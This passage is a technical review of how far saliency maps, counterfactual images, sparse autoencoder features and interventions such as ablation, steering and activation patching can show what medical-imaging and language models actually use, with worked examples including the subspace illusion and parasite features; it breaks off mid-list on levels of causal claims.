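In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on two public chest X-ray datasets. One dataset included outlines of each pneumothorax, and the other included boxes around possible pneumonia. The team trained networks only to detect whether the condition was present, then checked whether the maps marked the right pixels.

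They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the outline. As the cutoff for marking a pixel falls, the map covers more of the outline but usually also more of its surroundings. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off in one number, and a perfect map scores 1. For comparison, the team averaged all the outlines from the training and validation X-rays and used the result as the map for every patient.

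| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline. For pneumonia, the other seven did worse than that outline, which is the same for every patient. A map can therefore look reasonable to a radiologist because it marks where the condition usually occurs.

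Arun and colleagues also scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, as in the earlier experiment with the junco. A method passed if the map from the scrambled network resembled the original less than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. XRAI, the method that best matched the experts' outlines, failed on both sets, so it was not sensitive enough to what the network had learned. GradCAM and guided backpropagation passed on both. Guided backpropagation's result is surprising because it had produced nearly the same image of the junco with random weights. The standard may have been easier to meet here, since maps of different chest X-rays can look much alike.

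The team also trained a second network of the same design and compared the two networks' maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, six of the eight methods scored below 0.5 for pneumothorax. The networks may have used different cues, or the maps may have been very noisy. Either way, a radiologist who approved of the first network's maps would have learned little about the second network.

Arun and colleagues used existing outlines, so they could not say how well a radiologist would have done at the same task. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) added that comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. The team could then compare the second group's outlines and the saliency maps with the first two radiologists' outlines.

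They used IoU and a less strict measure, the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. One map of fluid around the lung had an IoU of 0.078 but still counted as a hit. GradCAM, applied to a group of 30 networks, did best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. The maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. One likely reason is that GradCAM produces a grid of 14 × 14 values, which is stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each value covers a square about 140 pixels across.

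The radiologists did not match each other closely either. Their best average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), GradCAM scored 56.1% higher than they did. The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present. Saporta and colleagues partly compensated for this by scoring the maps only where the network had correctly detected the finding.

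The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, which the networks detected very well, with a score of 0.969 where guessing gives 0.5. Yet the highest point of the GradCAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The networks might have relied on something other than the device, or they might have used the device while GradCAM marked the wrong place.

Saporta and colleagues explain why their measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose one model uses the right region of the image and another uses a confounder, and only one of two saliency methods correctly shows what a model uses. Poor overlap could come from the confounded model with either method, or from the sound model with the inaccurate method. In the last case, a hospital would reject a sound model because of a faulty map.

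High overlap between a map and a radiologist's outline is also ambiguous. An insensitive method can mark the usual site of a disease regardless of what the model does, and an accurate method can mark a lung because the model is responding to a tube in it. Overlap measures how well a map finds what a radiologist would find, which is useful for a tool that points out abnormalities but doesn't test whether the model uses the signs that radiologists recognize.

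The same uncertainty affects studies in which experts grade maps directly. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 GradCAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. These poor results don't show whether the problem was in the network or the maps.

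Some researchers avoid the faulty map by building the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that classifies each patch of the image separately and combines the results, so its map shows what each patch contributed. Over the ten findings in Saporta's test set, it was nearly as accurate as a standard network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908. Its map can be trusted to show which patches mattered, but a radiologist still has to guess what the model used within a patch.

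### How COVID-19 detectors found the hospital

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined these claims in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then varied it slightly, because random differences in training can lead to different models. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

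The models did well on X-rays from the sources used in training, but their performance dropped on X-rays from elsewhere. A drop alone does not identify a shortcut, since the new patients or machines might have been different. The team therefore used saliency maps and generative adversarial networks to investigate what the models were using. A generative adversarial network pairs one network that produces images with another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The team used these to see what would make an X-ray look positive or negative.

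According to the summary in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, the models used the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, other annotations, and the borders of the image. These cues worked because the positive and negative X-rays in the training data came largely from different sources, so a network could do well by learning to identify an image's source without learning anything about the disease. The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, warned that such shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors in clinical use.

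The saliency maps were useful here because they marked things that no radiologist would use to diagnose COVID-19, such as a letter in the corner of the image. Such marks are a reason to investigate, and in this case the failure on new data and the generated images also suggested that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease. A map confined to the lungs would not have shown that the models used real signs of the disease.

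One remedy is to remove everything outside the lungs, including markers and borders, before classifying the image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that did this. Its heat maps marked areas that radiologists had also identified as potentially important for COVID-19, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the databases. Removing the rest of the image also makes a heat map look more medical, because the map can only highlight the lungs.

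Shortcuts can survive this kind of cropping. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect one shortcut each. If a network that can use only sharpness, for example, separates positive from negative X-rays better than chance, sharpness is available as a shortcut in that dataset. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the lungs as much as the corners, so a radiologist looking at a map of a model that uses them could see only the lungs highlighted.

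This test examines the data, so it can't show that a particular model uses the shortcut. But it doesn't require an explanation of the model, and researchers could run it before training one. They would first have to think of sharpness as a possible shortcut.

### A shortcut that nobody suspects

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had a reason to look for shortcuts, and the ones they found were easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens without such a reason to look. They added artifacts to training images so that an artifact predicted the label, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on it. This let them test explanations against a known answer, which is rarely possible with a real medical model.

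The study tested saliency maps, as well as methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a named concept and methods that find the training images that most influenced an answer. None was effective when the user did not know which artifact to look for. They did especially badly with artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

The reason is clearest for concept methods, because a user who doesn't suspect blur won't ask about it. A saliency map doesn't require the user to ask about blur, but the user still has to interpret the map. If it highlights the background of an X-ray, a user who suspects blur may take this as evidence that the model uses it, but other users may attribute the highlighting to the map's imprecision. Expertise doesn't solve this problem, because radiologists are trained to recognize signs of disease, and the blur isn't one.

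Saliency maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact when it did not. If reviewers reject every model whose map highlights a marker or a border, they will therefore reject some that never used it.

### Changing the picture and asking what changed

A more direct method is to change an image until the model classifies it differently, then ask an expert how the two images differ. Researchers call the altered image a counterfactual. In the original proposal, as Boge and Mosig describe it, a counterfactual makes the smallest change to an input that would alter its classification. In medical imaging, a generative model usually makes the change so that the result still looks like a real scan or photograph.

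In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each photograph, they generated counterfactuals, which are similar images that a classifier rated as more or less likely to be melanoma. Dermatologists then described how the images differed.

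The dermatologists found that the classifiers used some of the signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a mole, but also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph. A saliency map could have marked the surrounding skin, but it could not have shown that the classifiers were responding to its texture. It would also have had no good way to show color balance, which affects every pixel.

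In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang and colleagues at Google applied a similar method to eight tasks involving photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They trained an image generator with guidance from each classifier, then used a program to search for the separate attributes of the generated images that most affected the classifier's output. A panel of experts from several fields saw the same images with more and less of each attribute.

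Many of the attributes were familiar to clinicians, including types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others had nothing to do with the patient's body. A classifier that predicted low hemoglobin from eye photographs responded to eye makeup, and one for abnormal chest X-rays responded to underexposure. An ophthalmologist alone might have identified the makeup but not known why it would predict hemoglobin, so Lang and colleagues included people who study social influences on health in the panel. They present the panel's explanations as hypotheses for further research.

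These studies tie the expert's recognition much more closely to the model's output than a gallery or a saliency map does. The expert sees a difference that was shown to change the output, rather than examples that a feature responded to. If the expert names the difference correctly, the name describes something that affects the model's answer. The studies also show the direction of the effect, so the panel could see whether more makeup raised or lowered the predicted risk.

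The expert may still name a difference that has little effect on the classifier. Suppose a generated image has darker pigment in a mole and slightly warmer color throughout than the original photograph, and the classifier's estimate for melanoma rises from 0.30 to 0.80. A dermatologist will probably notice the pigment first. If the darker pigment alone raises the estimate to only 0.35, while the warmer color alone raises it to 0.75, the dermatologist has accurately described a change that accounts for little of the increase. The changes that affect a classifier's output may also be too faint for anyone to see.

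Generators are likely to make such combined changes because they learn from real images. If darker moles in the training photographs usually came from a clinic with warmer lighting, a generator may change the mole's color and the lighting together. Lang's method tries to separate the attributes, but a single attribute may still combine several things that a person would name separately. Researchers can check by making the edit with ordinary editing software, for example by adding makeup to a photograph, and measuring the classifier's response.

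Counterfactual images also can't establish that the sign indicates disease in patients. Boge and Mosig point out that the ideal test would be to make the same change in the real world and see whether the disease status changes. Nobody can alter the shape of a patient's organ to match a generated scan. A counterfactual can show that a classifier uses pigment, but evidence that pigment indicates melanoma has to come from studies of patients.

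### Names that came from training

A generated image shows what changes a model's output, but it doesn't identify the feature inside the model that responds. Zafeiriou and colleagues studied the features inside a Gleason grading model, and their results connect named features to the model's output more firmly than most studies of medical models do. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 2,048 features, of which 69 have names, including 24 for cribriform glands.

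As with the cribriform features, all the names came from pathologists' outlines rather than from anyone looking at top examples. The team first trained the SAE on biopsies without any names, then on 812 small tissue samples with outlines of nine kinds of structure. For each structure, an added layer used the features to predict what share of three pathologists had marked each small square of tissue. The training penalized this layer for every feature it used, so it kept only the most useful ones, and the team gave those features the structure's name. Three of the nine structures were too rare for this to work.

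A separate network, the grader, then learned to assign Gleason patterns from all 2,048 features. To test whether the grader used the named features, the team set them to zero in its input and counted how many squares of tissue it still assigned to each pattern. As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matching the named set in size and in how often its features were active.

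| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For every pattern, the named set had a larger effect than any of the 20 random sets, so the p-value is 1/21, the lowest possible with 20 controls. The effect sizes are more persuasive than the p-value, because every random set removed less than 15% of the calls.

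The effects also went in the direction a pathologist would expect. Well-formed glands are typical of pattern 3, the least aggressive of the three patterns. Removing the features for them raised pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%, so the grader apparently uses well-formed glands as evidence against a higher grade.

About half of the pattern 4 calls survived the removal of all 34 named features, so much of the grader's evidence for that pattern must come from unnamed features, and the named ones only partly explain why it chose pattern 4. A likely reason, according to Zafeiriou and colleagues, is that pattern 4 covers the widest range of structures, and one of them, the glomeruloid gland, was among the three too rare to name.

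The control could have been stricter, because the team matched the random features on how often they were active but not on how strongly. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the SAE's features and carry a median of 42% of the activity in tumor tissue, compared with 12% elsewhere. Removing them may therefore take away much more of the grader's input from tumor tissue than removing random features that are mostly active in other tissue. Unnamed features with equally strong activity in tumors would make a better comparison, if there are enough of them.

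The evidence is also better for groups of features than for individual names. The team checked which structure each feature was most closely associated with, using samples kept out of the naming stage. All 16 features for well-formed glands and 20 of the 24 for cribriform glands matched their names. Only 3 of the 12 features for solid groups of tumor cells did, and only 1 of the 5 for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue at the center of a tumor gland. Most of these features also belonged to the set for cords of tumor cells, because the pathologists often outlined these structures together.

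Removing the five comedonecrosis features lowered pattern 5 calls by 65%, which shows that the grader depends on them when it assigns pattern 5. This is weak evidence that the grader uses comedonecrosis, because four of the five features were more closely associated with something else.

How the features were named limits what the study can show about recognition. Training adjusted the SAE so that a few features would predict pathologists' outlines of the structures that define the Gleason patterns, so an accurate grader that reads those features is likely to use them. If a pathologist had instead looked through galleries from an ordinary SAE and named 69 features on sight, removing those features might have had a much smaller effect, and the study gives no estimate of how much smaller.

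The result is also limited to a grader that the team built to read these features. They trained a similar network directly on the foundation model's embeddings, and it did slightly better on biopsies from the same source but worse on patterns 4 and 5 at another hospital. The removal experiment doesn't show which signs that network uses.

Named features also did not protect the grader from changes in equipment, the kind of problem that exposed the COVID-19 models. On biopsies scanned with a Leica instrument, the grader agreed with three pathologists about as well as they agreed with each other. On Hamamatsu scans of the same biopsies, its kappa with the first pathologist fell from 0.80 to 0.66, and with the second from 0.75 to 0.63. Zafeiriou and colleagues think the loss arises in the foundation model, before the SAE, because the network without named features was affected at least as much.

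### Radiology features that AI models name and judge

In radiology, researchers using SAEs have often left both the naming and the testing of features to AI models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, for example, MedGemma wrote the labels. A second copy of MedGemma was then given each feature's images and five labels, and had to pick the right one. Guessing would get about 20 of 100 features right. The second copy got 83 of 100 right for DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and 70 of 100 for BiomedParse, a biomedical one.

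This test is easier than it may sound. The 100 features were the ones whose top images showed the most consistent organs, and the four wrong labels came from other features chosen at random, so a judge could often reject a label about a head MRI just by noticing that the images were abdominal CT scans. The images also showed normal anatomy, so the labels describe body parts, scan types and patient characteristics, not signs that a radiologist would use for a diagnosis.

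The study included an untrained network, which most work on medical features lacks. The team scored a feature higher the more its top ten images showed the same organs and the fewer organs they showed in total. Across SAE settings, the best features averaged between 0.36 and 0.71 for DINOv3 and between 0.04 and 0.39 for BiomedParse, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Training made a clear difference for DINOv3, but BiomedParse did no better than the random copy at some settings. This fits the earlier suggestion that controls are most informative when the concept, unlike a word in a text, is not directly present in the input.

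But the team left the random network out of the labeling test, so nobody knows how many of that network's features MedGemma could have named. The team calls expert evaluation an important next step. They also found more coherent features in the general-purpose model than in the biomedical one. So, as with the tumor adipose patches, a radiologist who recognized an organ in a feature's images could not conclude that medical training had produced the feature.

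In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether features affect a model's output. They studied MAIRA-2, which reads chest X-rays and drafts the findings section of a radiology report. GPT-4o labeled almost all of the SAE's 16,384 features. The team gave it only the text that accompanied each X-ray, because they did not trust it to interpret the images. So a feature that responded to a shadow on the X-ray could get an accurate label only if the text mentioned the shadow.

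The AI model then used each label to predict which of about 200 new examples would activate the feature. The team scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level for random guessing. Even 0.75 is a modest standard, because a label vague enough to fit every example would have an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are active, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Vagueness was a problem, since recall was consistently higher than precision. The best labels were much more specific, such as one about placing or removing chest tubes, which scored 0.96.

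Bouzid and colleagues tested whether well-labeled features controlled MAIRA-2's reports by strengthening them one at a time while the model wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. An AI judge compared each report with the original and scored changes that matched the feature's label separately from those that didn't. The most successful feature produced the intended change and no others in only 11.3% of reports. Across all features, nothing changed in about 35% of cases.

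Raising a feature for fluid around the lung sometimes added a small effusion to the report, as the label suggests. In one example it also added a possible partial collapse of the lung, which often accompanies an effusion. Other effects are harder to explain. A feature labeled as immediate notification of findings by telephone had an F1 of 0.86, but raising it for one patient added a small pneumothorax and an effusion on the other side to the report, with no mention of a telephone call.

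Some of the failures may come from the method. Raising the effusion feature should change nothing if the report already describes effusions on both sides, and the AI judge may have missed or misread some changes. No radiologist checked the labels against the X-rays, and one might have found better names for some of the 98% of features that scored 0.75 or less, especially those that respond to something visible. But the telephone feature already had a label that predicted its activity well, and a radiologist who agreed with that label would not have expected a collapsed lung.

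## Can removing or steering a feature settle the question?

MAIRA-2's telephone feature had an accurate label but did not have the effect that the label suggested. Recognition only makes a label plausible, so researchers need some further test, such as removing or steering the feature. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that, in a common type of network, a readable concept need not affect the output. But removing or steering a feature cannot ensure that its label is faithful, although it is commonly proposed for this purpose. The intervention can make a used feature look unused or an unused one look used, and even when it correctly shows that a feature matters, the label may be wrong.

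### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output, meaning that the model stops producing the output when the feature is removed. Steering tests whether the feature is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the output. Neither tests whether the feature is specific, meaning that changing it affects nothing else, unless researchers also measure the outputs that should stay the same.

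Suppose removing a cribriform feature halves a grader's pattern 4 calls. If the calls for patterns 3 and 5 also fall by half, the feature may carry a general signal about tumor tissue. It is then necessary for many pattern 4 calls, but "cribriform glands" is a poor description of its role. A feature can also be sufficient but unnecessary if other features can do the same job, or necessary but insufficient if the model needs several features together.

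Specificity is often the hardest to show. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that intervening on a proposed feature often affects several behaviors, and that the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behavior, with no clear way to decide which one the model normally uses.

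### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of experiment on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari game console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped either one game or two.

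The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program might need, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors. Removing a transistor could stop only Donkey Kong if, for example, the other two games did not happen to use its operation while starting up. The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong failed without that transistor, but it is a mistake to name the transistor after the one task that revealed its effect.

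The transistors' activity was no better a guide. Some were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, so someone looking at a collection of their most active moments might have taken them for brightness detectors. But the five that Jonas and Kording present as examples had no direct role in setting brightness.

Labels such as "bed" may still be right, because a trained network may have more specialized parts than a general-purpose processor. But the study shows that three tasks are too few to establish that a part is specific to one task. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. For a feature labeled "cribriform glands", that would mean using tasks that differ only in whether they require recognizing those glands.

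### When later layers compensate

When part of a language model is removed, later layers can respond in ways that hide the effect. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, which carries information from one word to another, another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

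Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of a component's effect is hidden when later parts of the model compensate for its removal. They studied attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each head, they compared its direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the change in that score when they replaced the head's activity with activity from other text. Without compensation, the two should match. For many heads in later layers, the score changed by less than the head had contributed, although the compensation was usually incomplete. If a head contributes 3 points and later parts restore 2 of them, the score falls by only 1, and the head looks a third as important as it was.

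Backup components can look unimportant because they do little while the main ones are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that finds them by removing the main circuit and then checking which previously weak components have become important. A component's measured importance therefore depends on which other components are still working.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that the capacity to compensate is always present rather than triggered by damage, and that an ablation reveals only how much compensation appears after a change of one particular size. Setting a component to zero is a larger change on prompts where the component was more active, so an average over many prompts combines changes of different sizes. The paper also suggests that compensating components have been found only in late layers because the usual measurement becomes less reliable farther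 from the output.

A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, as the example of two redundant bed units showed. The evidence would be stronger if researchers tested several sizes of change and removed the feature together with its likely substitutes.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also make an unused feature look used. Suppose a feature's activity z is always between 4 and 6 on real inputs, and a later unit computes max(0, 3 − z). That unit is zero on every real input, so the output does not depend on z. But if researchers remove the feature by setting z to 0, the unit's value becomes 3, and the output may change a lot. If they instead set z to its average value of 5, the output stays the same, which correctly indicates that the model does not use the feature on real inputs.

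Steering a feature very strongly can also produce effects that never occur on real inputs. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z − 10), where z is the feature's value, and no input raises z above 10. The unit then has an effect only when researchers push z past 10 themselves. This is one reason to be cautious about results that appear only under very strong steering.

Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature, since most SAE features are inactive on most inputs. But setting many features to zero at once can still produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. For example, none of the features typical of tumors might be active on tumor tissue.

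Researchers sometimes have to put the model in unusual states to separate patterns that nearly always occur together, such as cribriform glands and dark nuclei. But an effect in such a state shows what the later layers can do with a feature, and they may do something different on ordinary slides.

### The subspace illusion

A more careful method uses only values the model itself produced. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, store part of its activity, and insert it while the model processes a second input. If activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the stored activity seems to carry the location.

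Researchers can also patch a single direction v of length 1. If h is the activity on the second input and h′ the activity on the first, the patched activity is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

This replaces the amount of v in h with the amount in h′ and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how it can mislead with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

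y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The third unit carries the information, while the first holds a copy of x that nothing reads. The second could change the output but is always zero.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the inert first unit with the dormant second one and leaves out the third. An input of 1 gives the activity (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching v from the second into the first gives

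(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, and patching the first or second unit alone would have changed nothing. The patch works because it reads a difference from the inert unit and writes part of it into the dormant one.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Removing v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as it would if the third unit were set to zero. The top-activating examples don't expose it either, because the activity along v is x/√2, so v ranks inputs in the same order as the unit the network uses. If x were the amount of cribriform tissue in a patch, a pathologist would recognize cribriform glands, and both interventions would appear to confirm that the network uses v.

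Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Their prompt describes Mary and John going to a store and ends just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about the order of the names to heads in later layers, and that the 3,072-unit MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. The team still searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were reversed. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

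The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Place | Direction found | Direction without its inert part | All activity at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, which is what one would expect of a direction that the model uses. (No part of the residual stream is strictly inert, so there the team removed the part that three important later heads do not read.)

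The MLP's 3,072 units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. When the team replaced the block's weights with random numbers, their search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not require anything the block learned.

The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these directions also stopped working without their inert parts. They show that a popular method of editing facts by changing a model's weights is closely related to patching along such directions. So a successful edit in one layer is not evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

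Researchers dispute whether all such directions are illusions. The MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and patching one of them would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because it should be possible to produce the effect in almost any MLP between two parts of a model that communicate. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a direction can represent something the model uses even if part of the direction is inert. This is a good reason not to reject every direction with an inert part, but it does not explain why the effect in the MLP depended so heavily on that part.

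### Parasite features

Removing the inert part doesn't help if both parts of a direction have a real function. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this more general problem in *Parasite Features*. They begin with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They then imagine adding a neuron whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model's output doesn't change.

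A direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's direction for singular and plural can now make gender appear to control the verb. Patching it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the model toward "are". The method has combined a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that changes the output, although the model never connects the two. The team calls this combination a parasite feature.

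In its simplest form, the intervention changes the activity h to

h + (r·(h′ − h))(r + λs)

Here r is the discriminating direction, s is a steering direction at right angles to it, and λ sets how strongly the intervention connects them. If the activity for the two genders differs by 2 along r and λ is 5, the intervention moves the activity by 10 along s. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear mapping can always connect the directions this way if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and the steering direction is reliable enough. They prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for mappings that only rotate the activity.

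This also happens in models without an added neuron. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the team found a mapping that let the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1, they used the topic of a sentence, entertainment or food, to control whether the model called the sentence's sentiment positive or negative. On average, the intervention made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other, even though the adjectives in the sentence had not changed.

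Their most worrying example is a feature in Llama 3.1 that seemed to carry a one from the units to the tens, as people do in addition. It seemed to do this because switching it off with a patch from 18 + 11 changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. A mathematics teacher could look at the two groups of sums this feature separates, correctly say that one group requires a carry, and then watch the intervention change the answer by exactly the expected 10.

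But the team could also use the carry to change answers by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each. A real carry should not change an answer by 7. When they removed the two dimensions their mapping had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Changing the feature was enough to change the answer in the expected way, but the model's addition did not seem to depend on it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that compensation could have hidden some loss, so the removal test alone doesn't settle the question, but the success with the other numbers makes their interpretation much more convincing.

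They also mapped what the model would write at each point in the two dimensions. For a mapping trained on ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay where the model writes a singular verb, and sentences with plural subjects lay where it writes a plural verb. In the parasitic cases, the two groups of inputs were separate, but both lay in a region where the intervention changed nothing, and the direction that changed the output ran across the direction that separated the groups. This check compares the intervention with the model's ordinary activity, which simply measuring whether the intervention succeeds does not do.

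All these examples came from searching for a direction with the desired effect. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could also combine a discriminating direction and a steering direction into one feature, but did not test this.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

The search is even less informative when the mapping can be more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a mapping of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions. These include that the network solves the task, keeps different inputs distinct in every layer, and can produce every output from some state of each layer. The mapping can then translate the network's states into the algorithm's steps and translate any changes back.

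They tested this on the task with the two names, using Pythia models and an algorithm that checks the order of the names before choosing one. When the mapping was complex enough, patching gave the answer the algorithm predicted essentially every time, even in models with random weights. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings came close to that fit only in the fully trained model.

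In these experiments, the mapping can perform computation that the researchers then attribute to the network. A partly random SAE's good scores on causal editing raise a similar worry. The proof does not apply directly to zeroing one feature of a fixed SAE, because that test has no flexible mapping. But if researchers search 131,000 features for one that produces the desired effect, some of their success may come from the search.

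The mapping failed on test sentences with names that weren't in its training sentences, so it had partly memorized the names. This is a good reason to test on new data. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their proof guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs.

### Which checks catch which errors?

Tests on new data can also show that a label depends on a coincidence in the original data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could respond to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which one the neuron responds to. In a real case they cite, a refusal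 feature found in chat conversations did not generalize to ordinary web text.

But new data would not have exposed every error described here. Makelov and colleagues found that their misleading direction still worked on sentences with different names, objects, places and wording. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples. Both rely on general properties of the model's activity, so they can generalize without being part of the model's normal computation.

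Matched random removals, like those in the Gleason study, show whether removing any similar set of features would have done as much damage. They can't show that a direction found by an extensive search is genuine, because the random directions were not found by such a search. A fairer control would repeat the search on a model with random weights, or for something the model should not do, such as choosing a verb by the subject's gender. If these searches succeed as often as the original one, the original result is little evidence that the direction is genuine.

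Predictions stated in advance are useful when they include what should not happen. Lee and colleagues argue that a planned test should be able to refute claims about a model's internals. The claim "this feature affects addition" is hard to refute, whereas "this feature can change the tens digit by one, but cannot be used to add 7" would have been refuted in Llama 3.1. For a cribriform feature, a team could predict before the experiment how much pattern 4 calls will fall and which other calls should stay the same.

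Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest deciding first what kind of causal claim a study wants to make. They use three levels from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- An associational claim is about what occurs together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activity whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal, but may not produce it.
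- An interventional claim is about the effect of a change. If changing that activity makes refusals more common, it affects refusal under the tested conditions. It may not be the model's usual mechanism, and the change may fail on new kinds of prompts.
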